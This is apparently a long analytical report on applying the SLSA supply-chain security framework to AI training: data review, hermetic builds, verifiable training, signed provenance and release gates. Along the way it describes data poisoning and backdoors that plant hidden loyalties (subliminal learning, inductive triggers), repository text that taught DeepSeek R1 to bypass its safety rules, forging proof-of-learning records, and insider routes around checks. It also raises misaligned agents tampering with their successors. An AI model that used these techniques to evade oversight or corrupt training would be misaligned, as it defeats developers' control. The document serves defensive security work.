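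The result is evidence against the idea that large data sets dilute an attack. Bigger models would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. Banerjee and Aarne also discuss a separate study of 24 models, in which Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

Outputting gibberish is a much simpler behavior than a secret loyalty, and the largest model Souly and colleagues trained was much smaller than current leading models. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that someone who plants documents on the public web could produce a sophisticated loyalty, because they would have little control over which documents survive filtering or how those documents affect the model. But simple attacks have already worked. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public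 code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it how to bypass its own safety rules.

An insider has better prospects than an outside attacker because they can study the company's filters, write documents to get past them, and reach the private data sets for post-training. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks on the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

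Sampling would not help much against 250 documents. If they were hidden among a billion others and a team read a million chosen at random, the team would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

Filters have a similar problem with scale. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, for their 5-trillion-parameter model, a filter that removed 99.9% of poisoned text would still let through enough for the attack to work if the attacker supplied 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would still suffice for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. But it also assumes that the filter never discards good text by mistake. Real filters do, and making them too strict produces a worse model.

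A developer could technically satisfy Source L4 for a training data set without any meaningful review. If the data set is plain text, the source control system can meet the requirement for readable changes by displaying ten million new lines, which two people then approve. If the data is stored elsewhere and the repository holds only its hash, the reviewers see one string replace another. An older draft of SLSA's threat list used almost exactly this case as an example of a change that a reviewer cannot meaningfully assess.

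### Data that looks harmless when read

The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would have looked strange to anyone who opened one, but other attacks leave nothing strange to find. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training. They repeated the experiment with a model that earlier training had made broadly harmful. The copy still picked up harmful tendencies, even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

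The effect seems to arise because the two models start from the same weights, so training one to imitate the other's output, on any subject, tends to pull its weights toward the other's. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single, sufficiently small training step. The shared starting weights also explain the effect's main limit, which is that it largely disappears when the two models come from different base models. This limit protects AI developers less than they might hope, because they often generate training data with their own earlier models.

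Banerjee and Aarne describe two later attacks that are even harder to catch by inspecting data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues poisoned post-training data so subtly that another language model could not filter it out, even when told how the attack worked and what the hidden behaviour looked like. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues showed that a model can infer both a trigger and a harmful behaviour that appear nowhere in its training data. They trained one model on the good goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's killer Terminator. A reviewer who read every training example would have found only good behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects any of these attacks in the data.

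Human ratings are hard to review because a rater who prefers answer A to answer B usually records little more than the preference, and honest raters often disagree. If an insider reversed a thousand ratings out of a million, all on one political subject, a random sample of a thousand would contain one reversed rating on average, and it would look like a difference of taste. A company could have a second group rate the same answers and look for disagreement that clusters by subject, but it would have to think of the right subject.

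Two-party review can still cover how the data was produced. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise any change to a data set, and that the company record every filter and transformation it applies. For generated data, reviewers could read the program and instructions that produced it, and the record should name the model that generated each sample. Because of subliminal learning, that name may be more informative than the sample. The generating model is much like a dependency in a build, so anyone who approves the data also relies on that model's provenance. If the model has a secret loyalty, its successor could acquire that loyalty through the data even if two honest people approved every step.

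### AI agents as authors and reviewers

SLSA's rule assumes that people write changes at a pace other people can follow. At the leading AI developers, models now write most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leadership estimates the share at more than 90% when scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

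Agents are also taking over some decisions about what to do. Campbell (2026) reported in September that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work.

If an engineer tells one agent to write a change and another to review it, then approves the result, the record may show three accounts, but under SLSA's rule there is only one party, because a trusted person has to be human. If one treats the writing agent as a tool, the engineer is the author and another person must review the change. If one treats it as an untrusted author, two people must review the change, and the engineer can be one of them. Either way, at least one person other than the engineer must review it. SLSA's threat list also includes a person who controls both their own account and a privileged bot, and can use the two together to approve their own change.

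The exception for trusted robots is a possible loophole. A company could put an agent's program, weights and system prompt under strict review, then argue that nobody can unilaterally influence it. That might satisfy the wording, which mentions only the robot's identity and codebase, but one engineer can still write the instructions that a coding agent follows. The exception makes much more sense for a program that copies files between repositories, because the person who starts it has little say over what it produces.

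Public descriptions of review at these companies don't make clear whether a second person is always involved. Keegan, in *🤖 75%*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that all of the AI-written code is "approved by engineers". If the engineer who launched the agent gives that approval, only one party has agreed to the change. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's code, and it has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. The reviewer is a useful extra check, but the test covered accidental bugs, not code written to get past Claude.

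An automated reviewer may also share the author's faults. If a model reviews a change that it or a closely related model wrote, a secret loyalty could affect both the writing and the review. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers because a model that helps to build its successor would have many chances to tamper with it. Using a reviewer from a different developer would reduce the overlap in faults, but would require showing the code to that developer's model.

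Meanwhile, human reviewers have far more to read. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying he shipped 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Reviewing the 27 at ten minutes each would take a colleague four and a half hours, and that colleague would presumably have agents to supervise too.

So far the extra load has slowed review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is mildly reassuring, because reviewers who had stopped reading the code would have finished faster, commented less and asked for fewer revisions. But the study measured effort across ordinary software work and did not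 test whether reviewers would notice a malicious change. It also shows that careful review limits how much companies gain from agents, which gives them a reason to drop the second human reviewer.

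## Hosted, isolated and hermetic builds applied to training

Two-party review protects a model only if the training run uses the approved inputs and nothing else. Having two people read every line of the training code doesn't help if someone swaps a file on the cluster an hour into the run. The Build track covers this part of the process with rules about where a build runs and what can reach it. Four properties matter here, and people often confuse them.

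| Property | What it requires | Where SLSA asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Every build step runs on a build service, on shared or dedicated machines, and never on someone's workstation | Build L2 |
| Isolated | Nothing outside the build influences it, unless the build itself asked for that influence | Build L3 |
| Hermetic | The build declares all its steps, sources and dependencies in advance, by references that cannot change, and runs without network access | SLSA 4 in version 0.1; no level in version 1.2 |
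| Reproducible | Running the same steps on the same inputs gives an identical file, bit for bit | SLSA 4 in version 0.1, as a best effort; no level in version 1.2 |

Hermetic and reproducible builds are still only candidates for a future Build L4, so a company's training can meet the highest current build level without being hermetic or reproducible.

Being hermetic and being reproducible are also separate properties. A build that downloads a component from a website is not hermetic, but it is reproducible for as long as the website serves the same file. A hermetic build can still give a different result every time if the result depends on which of two processors finishes first, as it usually does in training.

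The top level of SLSA version 0.1 also required builds to be parameterless, meaning that a user could choose the build's source and entry point but nothing else that affected the output. For a training run, the learning rate and data mixture would have to be in a reviewed file, not in the command that starts the run. Version 1.2 recommends something similar because a verifier can easily check the name of one repository, but not a list of commands that changes with every build.

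### Hosting, and how much Build L3 leaves open

The hosting requirement is easy to apply to training. Large models are pre-trained on clusters, and a company's own cluster counts as hosted because SLSA allows dedicated machines. The risk lies in the smaller jobs before and after the main training run. An engineer might convert a checkpoint or do a short round of post-training on their own workstation because it is quicker, and the resulting model is then only as trustworthy as that workstation. The cluster's job scheduler would also have to act as the control plane and sign the provenance.

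Build L3 adds isolation, but only for what SLSA calls a "well-intentioned build". The platform has to stop outsiders from interfering, but it can let the producer design a risky build. Suppose a training script downloads the newest version of a data set from a website whenever a run begins. The run still counts as isolated because the script itself started the download. If somebody who controls the website briefly serves a different file as a run begins, the provenance will still list the correct script, repository and platform. It may not list the file, because the dependency list is only best effort.

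SLSA also lets an isolated build call a remote execution service, or a machine that the producer supplies, outside the platform's trust boundary. A company could run a small, well-protected build service that only sends the training job to a poorly secured cluster and collects the weights. SLSA's guidance applies a level's requirements to every system that supplies information for the provenance. A cluster that only trains the model and returns the weights might fall outside those requirements, so the weights could carry Build L3 provenance even if the cluster didn't meet them. Anyone who checks a model's provenance should therefore find out whether the machines that did the training are inside the boundary.

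### Isolation over several weeks

An ordinary software build takes minutes or hours, and the platform can throw away the build environment afterwards. Training takes much longer, which matters because one of SLSA's questions for assessing a platform is how long a compromised build environment could remain active. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.8 days of active training on 48 chips for a small language model with 1.6 billion parameters. An environment compromised at the start of that run could remain active for about a month.

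SLSA treats all the machines in a distributed build as one environment, so the constant traffic between them doesn't break isolation, though traffic from other jobs on the cluster could. Builds must be isolated even from other builds of the same project, which is strict by the standards of research. If every member of a team can write to the folder where a run saves its checkpoints, one person's experiment can replace another's weights, so the cluster fails the requirement.

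SLSA doesn't specify whether a training run that crashes and resumes is one build or two. If it counts as one, the platform has to protect the saved checkpoints for the whole run and attest to every replacement machine. Treating each stretch between restarts as its own build seems cleaner, because the last checkpoint of one stretch becomes a dependency of the next, and a verifier can follow the hashes from the random starting weights to the finished model. The developer should include the hash of each build's starting checkpoint in the external parameters, which L3 requires the provenance to list in full.

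Engineering problems split OPEN-1B's training run into seven segments, each of which resumed from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some of the previous segment's steps. The team compared hashes of the model's state on the repeated steps to confirm that the new segment had picked up exactly where it should. An ordinary training run could not use this check because its repeated steps would produce slightly different results.

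Caches are another way for one run to affect another. Training clusters save intermediate results that many runs need, such as filtered and tokenized text. SLSA requires a build's output to be identical whether or not it uses the cache. It gives the example of a cache that identifies each compiled file only by its source code. An attacker could compile the password-checking file with an option that makes every check succeed, and later builds would use that version. In training, someone could run the data filter with altered settings and save the result under the usual name, where the next run would find it.

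SLSA's remedy is to label each cache entry with a hash of everything that went into it, and either let only the control plane write to the cache or require L3 provenance for every entry. This works for training data because filtering and tokenising normally give the same result each time, so anyone can redo them and compare. The developer would learn very little from comparing a model trained with the cache to one trained without it, unless training itself were repeatable.

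### Engineers who step in during a run

Long training runs rarely go entirely to plan, so engineers monitor them and may lower the learning rate, skip a batch of data that destabilizes training, or restart from an earlier checkpoint. Someone tampering with the run would need much the same access as the engineers who make these changes.

SLSA's closest example is a project owner who logs in to a build machine. Build L3 treats the remote session as an external parameter, and the verifier rejects the result. More generally, an L3 platform may not open any service that allows remote influence unless the provenance records every such interaction as an external parameter.

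This answer is hard to apply to training because the verifier's expectations are set before the run and can't list unplanned interventions. Rejecting every run in which an engineer intervened could force the developer to throw away a month of work, but accepting all such runs would remove the rule's protection.

The other difficulty is that the provenance may record access without recording actions. SLSA says that it would list the attacker's "access and/or actions", so an entry could show that an engineer logged in at 2:14 a.m. and stayed for nine minutes without showing whether they read a log or overwrote part of the model.

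A developer could limit how engineers intervene in a training run. Some interventions can be written into the training code as rules, which reviewers see before the run. OPEN-1B's code skipped five training steps whenever a standard measure of instability, the size of the proposed change to the weights, passed a set limit. The rule was triggered twice in 80,957 steps, and nobody had to intervene manually. For changes the rules don't cover, the engineer could stop the run, get a colleague to approve a new configuration, and start a new build from the last checkpoint. The provenance would then show two ordinary builds with a reviewed change between them.

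If somebody has to log in during an emergency, the safest course is to discard everything the machines produced after the login and resume from the last checkpoint before it. OPEN-1B has a released checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a typical step in the main stage took 28 seconds, so this would have lost at most about 47 minutes of training. A larger model that saves its state as often would lose a similar amount of time, although each minute would cost far more. None of these measures restricts what the cluster's administrators can do.

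### Pre-training on a frozen corpus

Pre-training is the stage best suited to hermeticity. The developer can finish collecting and filtering the text before the run starts, hash every file, and give the run a list of those hashes. The training code, libraries and starting weights can go on the same list. "No network access" would have to mean no access beyond the cluster, since the machines must exchange data to train one model together.

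The order of the data is also an input, because a model that reads the same documents in a different order ends up with different weights. Ordinary data loaders make the order depend on how many chips are in use, so it can change when a machine fails. Donaghy and colleagues instead derived the whole order from one seed, the starting value for a random number generator. Three sets of generators chose which source supplied the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of documents within each file. The program then cut the stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. Each training step used the same windows however many chips were in use, although the chip that read a given window could change.

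Even a complete list of files may leave out things that affect the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) includes the chip model, its driver, the way the machines connect and the versions of numerical libraries among the inputs that together determine a model. SLSA version 0.1 would have covered some of these inputs, because its top level required provenance to record the build machine's initial state and all other dependencies.

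### Reinforcement learning with live inputs

Reinforcement learning is harder to make hermetic. A model that is learning to use tools may search the web, run programs and query databases thousands of times during training, and its score may come from another company's model or from people. The developer can fix some of these inputs before the run but can only record others as they arrive.

| Input | Can the developer fix it in advance? | Can someone replay it later? |
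|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions and example conversations | Yes, by hash | Yes |
| The developer's own reward model | Yes, by hash | Yes |
| A reward model that another company hosts | No, since its owner can change it | The scores, but not the computation behind them |
| Human ratings | Only if the raters finish before the run | The ratings, but not the raters' reasons |
| Programs that the model writes and runs | The machine image they run on | Usually, unless they depend on timing |
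| Web searches and live pages | Only by substituting a saved copy of the web | The responses that the run received |

Several of these could move from recorded to fixed with some loss of quality. Raters could finish their work before training begins, and the developer could freeze a reward model trained on their ratings, but the ratings would then cover answers from an older version of the model. A saved copy of the web would make searches hermetic but would give the model less practice with pages that change or fail to load.

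Recording the web pages a model retrieves during training is less useful than declaring them beforehand, because nobody can review a page in advance if the model finds it halfway through the run. A record still gives investigators something to examine, and it would expose an insider who set up a website for the model to find, if someone thought to look.

Rounding errors can also make replay fail. The model writes each search query by sampling tokens from its own probabilities. If the replayed model differs from the original by even a tiny rounding error, it may eventually sample a different token and search for something else, so the recorded response no longer matches the query. An auditor can avoid this by taking the recorded conversations as given and checking only how training on them changed the weights, but somebody then has to check separately that the model produced those conversations.

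The software itself can cause such a mismatch. Developers often use one program to generate a model's answers quickly and another to train on them, and the two can compute noticeably different probabilities for the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that makes these probabilities match bit for bit, regardless of how many chips share the model. Hatta describes how two open-source projects, SGLang and slime, together achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. They built on a technique from the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model but cut throughput by about 61.5%. SGLang reduced that loss to about 34%.

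### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in single precision. Adding a millionth to a hundred million and then subtracting a hundred million gives zero, because rounding discards the millionth, whereas doing the subtraction first gives a millionth.

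A training step contains an enormous number of such sums. A graphics chip splits each one among many small processors and, in the fastest mode, adds their partial results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The resulting differences start in the last digits, but they can grow because each step builds on the weights from the step before.

Fixing the random seed does not guarantee that repeated training runs will match. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) used seeds throughout its experiments on small language models, but the prediction error of repeated runs with the same configuration still differed by up to about 0.02 nats. In some unstable configurations, rounding could determine whether a run stalled.

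Software libraries offer a deterministic mode that forces a fixed order of additions, so the same machine gives the same result every time. A different type of chip may still give a different result, because it divides the work differently. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed gives a different sequence on each kind of hardware.

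For SLSA's purposes, this removes the simplest way of checking a build, which is to repeat it and compare the results. If two honest runs give different weights, an auditor can't tell from a mismatch whether anyone tampered with the original run.

### Checks that tolerate small differences

One response is to accept a result that is close enough. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed that a developer save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in each stretch of training. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures the distance between the result and the saved checkpoint. The stretch passes if the distance is below a threshold δ. To save effort, the verifier repeats only the stretches with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger would have to make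 large changes.

The scheme was meant mainly to show that somebody had done the work of training a model and had not stolen it. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a way to forge the record. The forger invents a starting point and places fake checkpoints between it and the stolen weights, with neighbours differing by less than δ. They then alter the training data until a training step barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints, the weights stay close enough to the second checkpoint to pass.

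In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that this attack worked only under lenient settings and that a verifier could stop it by requiring more frequent checkpoints. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked under a range of settings. A forger could also exploit the rule about large changes to steer the verifier towards stretches the forger had chosen. The team, which included several of the original scheme's inventors, concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training behaves.

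The tolerance helps an insider who wants to plant a secret loyalty as well as a thief. The verifier must set δ high enough to allow honest rounding errors, and no one knows how much deliberate change would also fall within it. Some newer schemes still carry this risk. *SciCheck* (2026) has a verifier repeat random segments of a run and measure how far the results are from the recorded weights, but it prevents some forgery by making the trainer commit to the checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the verifier will draw.

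### Checks that require an exact match

The alternative is to remove the differences, so that any mismatch is evidence of an error or tampering. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did this for a trainer and an auditor with different chips. Both compute at higher precision than the model needs and round after each operation, which removes most discrepancies. The two results occasionally still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded in close cases and the auditor follows the log.

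The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints as they go and combine the hashes into a single value. If the two values differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. A dishonest trainer could choose roundings to suit themselves, but very few of the logged choices affected the auditor's result, and the trainer would still have to use the agreed data. The auditor has to see the model's weights and repeat the entire run. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

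OPEN-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, extended exact repetition to a full pre-training run of 400 billion tokens. Its software performs every operation in a fixed order and produces bit-for-bit identical results on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple hardware. Anyone can check a training step by rerunning each chip's share of the work in turn on a single machine and comparing the result with the published hash. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one chip of the kind Gensyn used would take roughly three and a half years, so the team wants many people to check a few steps each. Auditors have to trust the proprietary software library that makes exact repetition possible.

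Training OPEN-1B this way was slow. Standard software ran about five times as fast on the same cluster, or nearly seven times as fast when hashing at every step is included. The team also trained at 8-bit precision to limit the slowdown, and the model's prediction error differed by about 0.2 nats from that of a 16-bit comparison run. No leading developer would accept a fivefold slowdown on its largest run for an audit.

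Most of that overhead comes from supporting every kind of hardware. A developer that checks its own runs on its own chips needs only the deterministic mode. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode reduced throughput in the backward pass of attention by up to 37.9%, and their improved scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. They describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, where engineers want it for finding faults. If so, some developers may already have most of what they need to replay parts of a run exactly.

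*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows what such a check could look like for fine-tuning. The trainer records a hash for every step and saves full checkpoints at intervals, then seals the record before the auditor picks steps at random. As well as the weights, each checkpoint has to include the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generators, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place in the data, or the replay will diverge from the original run. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

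Random checks are much more likely to catch someone who cuts corners throughout a training run than someone who tampers with a single step. Xia and colleagues calculate that 10 checks on a 200-step run have a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten bad steps, but only a 5% chance of catching a lone bad step. An auditor would have to check 74 of the 200 steps for a 90% chance of hitting at least one of five bad ones. An insider who replaces the weights once, between two steps, leaves only one bad step, so the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats.

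Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a tampered step by first checking steps with unusual recorded values. This picked out 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which the trainer had skipped an update. An insider who knows how the system ranks steps could try to make a tampered step look ordinary.

Cryptography can in principle prove that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it or seeing the weights, but such proofs remain far too slow for whole training runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) needed about 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step, even though it trained only a small add-on to the model. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take almost two days. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proof of every training step impractical for large language models. It instead proves how the finished model scores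 on questions that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. This method could help to show that a developer did not swap models before a test, but it doesn't show how the model was trained.

Hatta considers full reproduction of a trillion-parameter model unrealistic at 2026 prices and suggests rebuilding only samples of the training. Based on the arithmetic above, a developer worried about insiders would do better to replay more of post-training than of pre-training. Post-training is the smaller and more influential stage, and replaying all of it may be affordable even if replaying a tenth of pre-training is not.

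### What a hermetic run proves

If the platform enforces hermeticity as claimed, a hermetic run proves that nothing undeclared entered the model, such as an extra data set, a changed download or a manual edit to the weights. This would rule out many of an insider's easiest attacks, because the insider would have to tamper with a declared input, where reviewers might see it. If a secret loyalty came to light a year later, investigators would know that its cause was somewhere in the declared code, data, settings or starting checkpoint, and they could use the hashes to check whether the archived copies were the ones the run had used.

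It does not prove that the declared inputs were harmless. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not remove biases from a model, but say it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That seems too strong, since knowing which documents a model was trained on is very different from knowing what it learned from them. Xia and colleagues say their system does not address harmful data that the trainer has openly declared. If someone had poisoned OPEN-1B's corpus before the team froze it, every step would still replay perfectly.

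## Signed provenance and the check before a model is released

A list of declared inputs is useful only if it is accurate and somebody compares it with what the company meant to use. SLSA covers accuracy by requiring Build L3 provenance to be "unforgeable" and leaves the comparison to a verifier. Both depend on trusted people more than SLSA's wording suggests.

### What "unforgeable" means

SLSA requires the platform to keep the signing key in a secure store that only the build service's own account can use. The environment that runs the tenant's steps must have no access to the key. The control plane must write or verify every field of the provenance, so that the tenant's steps cannot insert or change anything.

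A researcher who submits a training job therefore can't sign a false record or get the control plane to sign one. An engineer who maintains the control plane still could, because the conditions restrict only tenants. Version 0.1 called the same requirement "non-falsifiable", which wasn't literally true either.

Build L2 requires the control plane to generate or verify every provenance field, except that the tenant's build steps may fill in the output's hash and any field L2 does not require, including the list of dependencies. The L3 text repeats the requirement but refers back to the L2 exceptions, so it isn't clear who may write the dependency list at L3. This rarely matters for a small program, but a model's dependency list would normally include the data set and the starting checkpoint. SLSA calls for each platform to document which fields tenants can write without a check, and anyone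 verifying a model should read that document before relying on the list.

### A provenance record for a fine-tuning run

A hypothetical company fine-tunes its base model to answer legal questions. The table shows simplified provenance, with every hash shortened to four characters.

| Field | Value in this example | Who sets it | Does the verifier check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Checkpoint 7c2e | The control plane or the training job | Yes, against the file |
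| Builder | The company's release cluster | The control plane | Yes, against the roots of trust |
| Build type | Fine-tuning job, version 3 | The control plane | Yes |
| External parameters | Code repository and revision; configuration file; starting checkpoint a1f3; data list d05b | The researcher | Yes, every one |
| Internal parameters | Machine image; type of chip | The cluster's operators | No |
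| Resolved dependencies | Exact code commit; libraries | The control plane or the training job, as best effort | Optional |
| Run details | Start and finish times; job number; hash of the training log | The control plane | No |

Only the subject, builder, build type and external parameters are compulsory.

The starting checkpoint is among the external parameters because the researcher asked for it by its hash. Under SLSA, that field contains only the values the tenant passed to the platform. If the researcher had asked for the checkpoint named "latest", the field would contain the word "latest", and the hash would go in the dependency list, which may be incomplete. A cluster that accepts only hashes avoids this problem.

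The company could also follow SLSA's preference and put both hashes in the configuration file, where reviewers would approve them along with the code. But anyone tracing the model's history would have to open the file to see which checkpoint the run started from.

### Settings that nobody checks

External parameters come from outside the platform, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires verifiers to check them. Internal parameters come from the platform's operators, and SLSA treats them as trusted. The platform may leave them out, and verifiers don't need to check them. They are meant for debugging, investigating incidents and repeating builds.

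This is reasonable if the verifier trusts the operators, and checking the recorded settings would give little assurance against a dishonest operator, who could omit an incriminating one. But it is a serious gap if an operator is the attacker. Suppose someone on the cluster team adds an altered data-loading library to the standard machine image, so the model trains on certain documents 50 times instead of once. The code repository, the data list and the starting checkpoint are all correct. Two people reviewed the training code and found nothing, because the change isn't in it. The provenance may include the image's hash, but the verifier has no reason to look at it.

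A company that runs its own cluster also decides which settings are internal. If engineers moved the data mixture proportions from the configuration file to a cluster default, the verifier would stop checking them. Build L3 would allow this as long as no tenant could change the default. A build's exchanges with the control plane and the caches don't appear in the provenance, because SLSA considers them covered by the verifier's trust in the builder.

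An AI developer could go further than SLSA by having its verifier check the internal parameters, for instance by requiring an approved machine image with its own provenance. An operator who controls the provenance could still falsify these parameters. But many more people can probably change a machine image than can change the program that signs the records, so the check would stop some of them.

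### Following the hashes from pre-training to serving

The legal model passes through several stages, and each one needs its own signed statement.

| Stage | Signed statement | Model going in | Model coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Provenance | None | a1f3 |
| Post-training | Provenance | a1f3 | 7c2e |
| Evaluation | Test results | 7c2e | 7c2e, unchanged |
| Conversion | Provenance | 7c2e | e90b |
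| Serving | Record of the file loaded | e90b | None |

The hash of the model going into each stage has to equal the hash of the model that came out of the stage before.

Now suppose an insider replaces the stored checkpoint, after the evaluators have finished with it, with one whose hash is 5d88. The conversion platform correctly records 5d88 as its input and 04fa as its output, and the servers load 04fa. The conversion provenance is validly signed and matches the file on the servers, so a verifier that checks only the last build would accept the model. Checking one stage further back would show that nobody had tested 5d88 and that no approved training run had produced it.

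The comparison works only if each hash describes the file that the stage used. If someone alters the weights in the cluster's memory before the control plane first hashes them, a1f3 will be the hash of the altered model, and all the later hashes will match. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Similarly, if the control plane hashes one copy of a checkpoint and the training job reads another, the record will be wrong. The control plane should therefore fetch the file itself and give the job the copy it has hashed.

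An insider could also add a stage openly by submitting an ordinary job that fine-tunes 7c2e on 400 documents of their own and produces 5d88. The provenance would accurately connect 5d88 to 7c2e, and every hash in the chain would match. Only the data list would differ from what was expected. The verifier therefore needs to check the hashes and also compare every stage against set expectations, including which stages there should be and in what order.

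SLSA makes checks on the earlier stages optional, but for a model they do most of the work.

### When a test result still applies

The evaluators tested 7c2e, but users get e90b. The conversion provenance can show that an approved program made e90b from 7c2e, but not that the two behave alike, because storing the weights at lower precision may change some answers. The safest choice is to rerun all the tests on e90b, but the company could instead write a rule for when the old results still apply.

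Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, give such a rule. An earlier result is valid for a new release only if it meets six conditions:

- An authorised key signed it.
- The definition of the test has not changed.
- The new release is for the same use and setting.
- Everything the test depends on has the same hash as before.
- The result has not expired.
- The result was a pass.

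The fourth condition excludes a converted model by default. A company can accept files that are equivalent rather than identical, but it must write that exception into its policy, where people can review it. For the legal model, the exception might allow results for 7c2e to apply to e90b if the approved converter produced e90b and a shorter set of tests gives nearly the same scores.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a release gate, a program that decides whether a model can be released, and tested it against nine manipulations and faults. These included results from an earlier version, records edited after signing, and results that a team had signed for its own work. A simple gate that released the model whenever all the scheduled tests had passed stopped one. A gate that also checked for valid signatures stopped three, and the full gate stopped eight. The full gate itself determined which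 tests were required, so someone who controlled the scheduling program could delay a release but not skip a test.

All three gates missed a test that depended on something nobody had declared. To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a stage of a machine-learning pipeline only if one of its declared inputs has changed. Reusing old results avoided 83.4% of the work. But for 3.3% of the changes, the tool reused a result even though the code or configuration behind it had changed. This happened in 31% of the projects, and evaluation stages were the most exposed. Automatically adding the code that each stage imports to its declared inputs reduced the rate to 0.4%, and reuse still avoided 81.6% of the work.

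These were presumably honest oversights, and a large AI developer's pipelines may be better or worse than public ones. An insider could exploit the same weakness by editing a helper file that the test program uses but does not declare, so that an old passing result is still reused. Rerunning a random share of the reused tests at each release would help. If the company reruns a fraction ρ of them, an undeclared dependency that affects n releases goes unnoticed with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Rerunning a tenth of the tests lowers that probability to about 12% after 20 releases, but that is a long time to serve a tampered model.

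The full gate also assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key, that the testers report what they measured, and that the gate's own code and policy are safe.

### What a verifier does

A verifier needs its roots of trust before it can check provenance. SLSA describes these as a table that lists, for each pair of signing key and builder, the highest SLSA level the verifier trusts that pair to meet. The verifier may set that level below the one the platform claims. The table pairs keys with builders because a genuine key can sign provenance that names the wrong platform. A verifier should accept GitHub's key for builds on GitHub Actions but not for builds on Google's service.

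SLSA requires a build platform to use different builder identities for modes with different security, and it recommends different signers. An AI developer would have similar reasons to separate its research cluster from its release cluster. If both used one builder identity and one signing key, the provenance would not distinguish a checkpoint from a loosely run experiment from one produced on the protected system.

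The verifier then checks the signature, the hash and the expectations, as it would for ordinary software. Before it checks the expectations, it also confirms that the statement is provenance in the expected format and looks up the level for that key and builder, with Build L1 as the default. For a model, it should then repeat the process for each dependency, starting with the previous checkpoint.

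One of the three ways SLSA suggests to form the expectations is "trust on first use", in which the verifier accepts the first version of a program and raises an alert when the provenance of a later version differs. This suits a backup program that comes from the same repository for years, but it suits models badly because each new one is likely to have different data, settings and starting checkpoint. The verifier would raise an alert every time, and people would learn to ignore it.

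The verifier can also get its expectations from the producer or from the source repository. A developer could combine the two by recording the approved code, data list and starting checkpoint on a protected branch before a run begins. A record written afterwards would be much weaker, since somebody could copy the values from whatever run had taken place.

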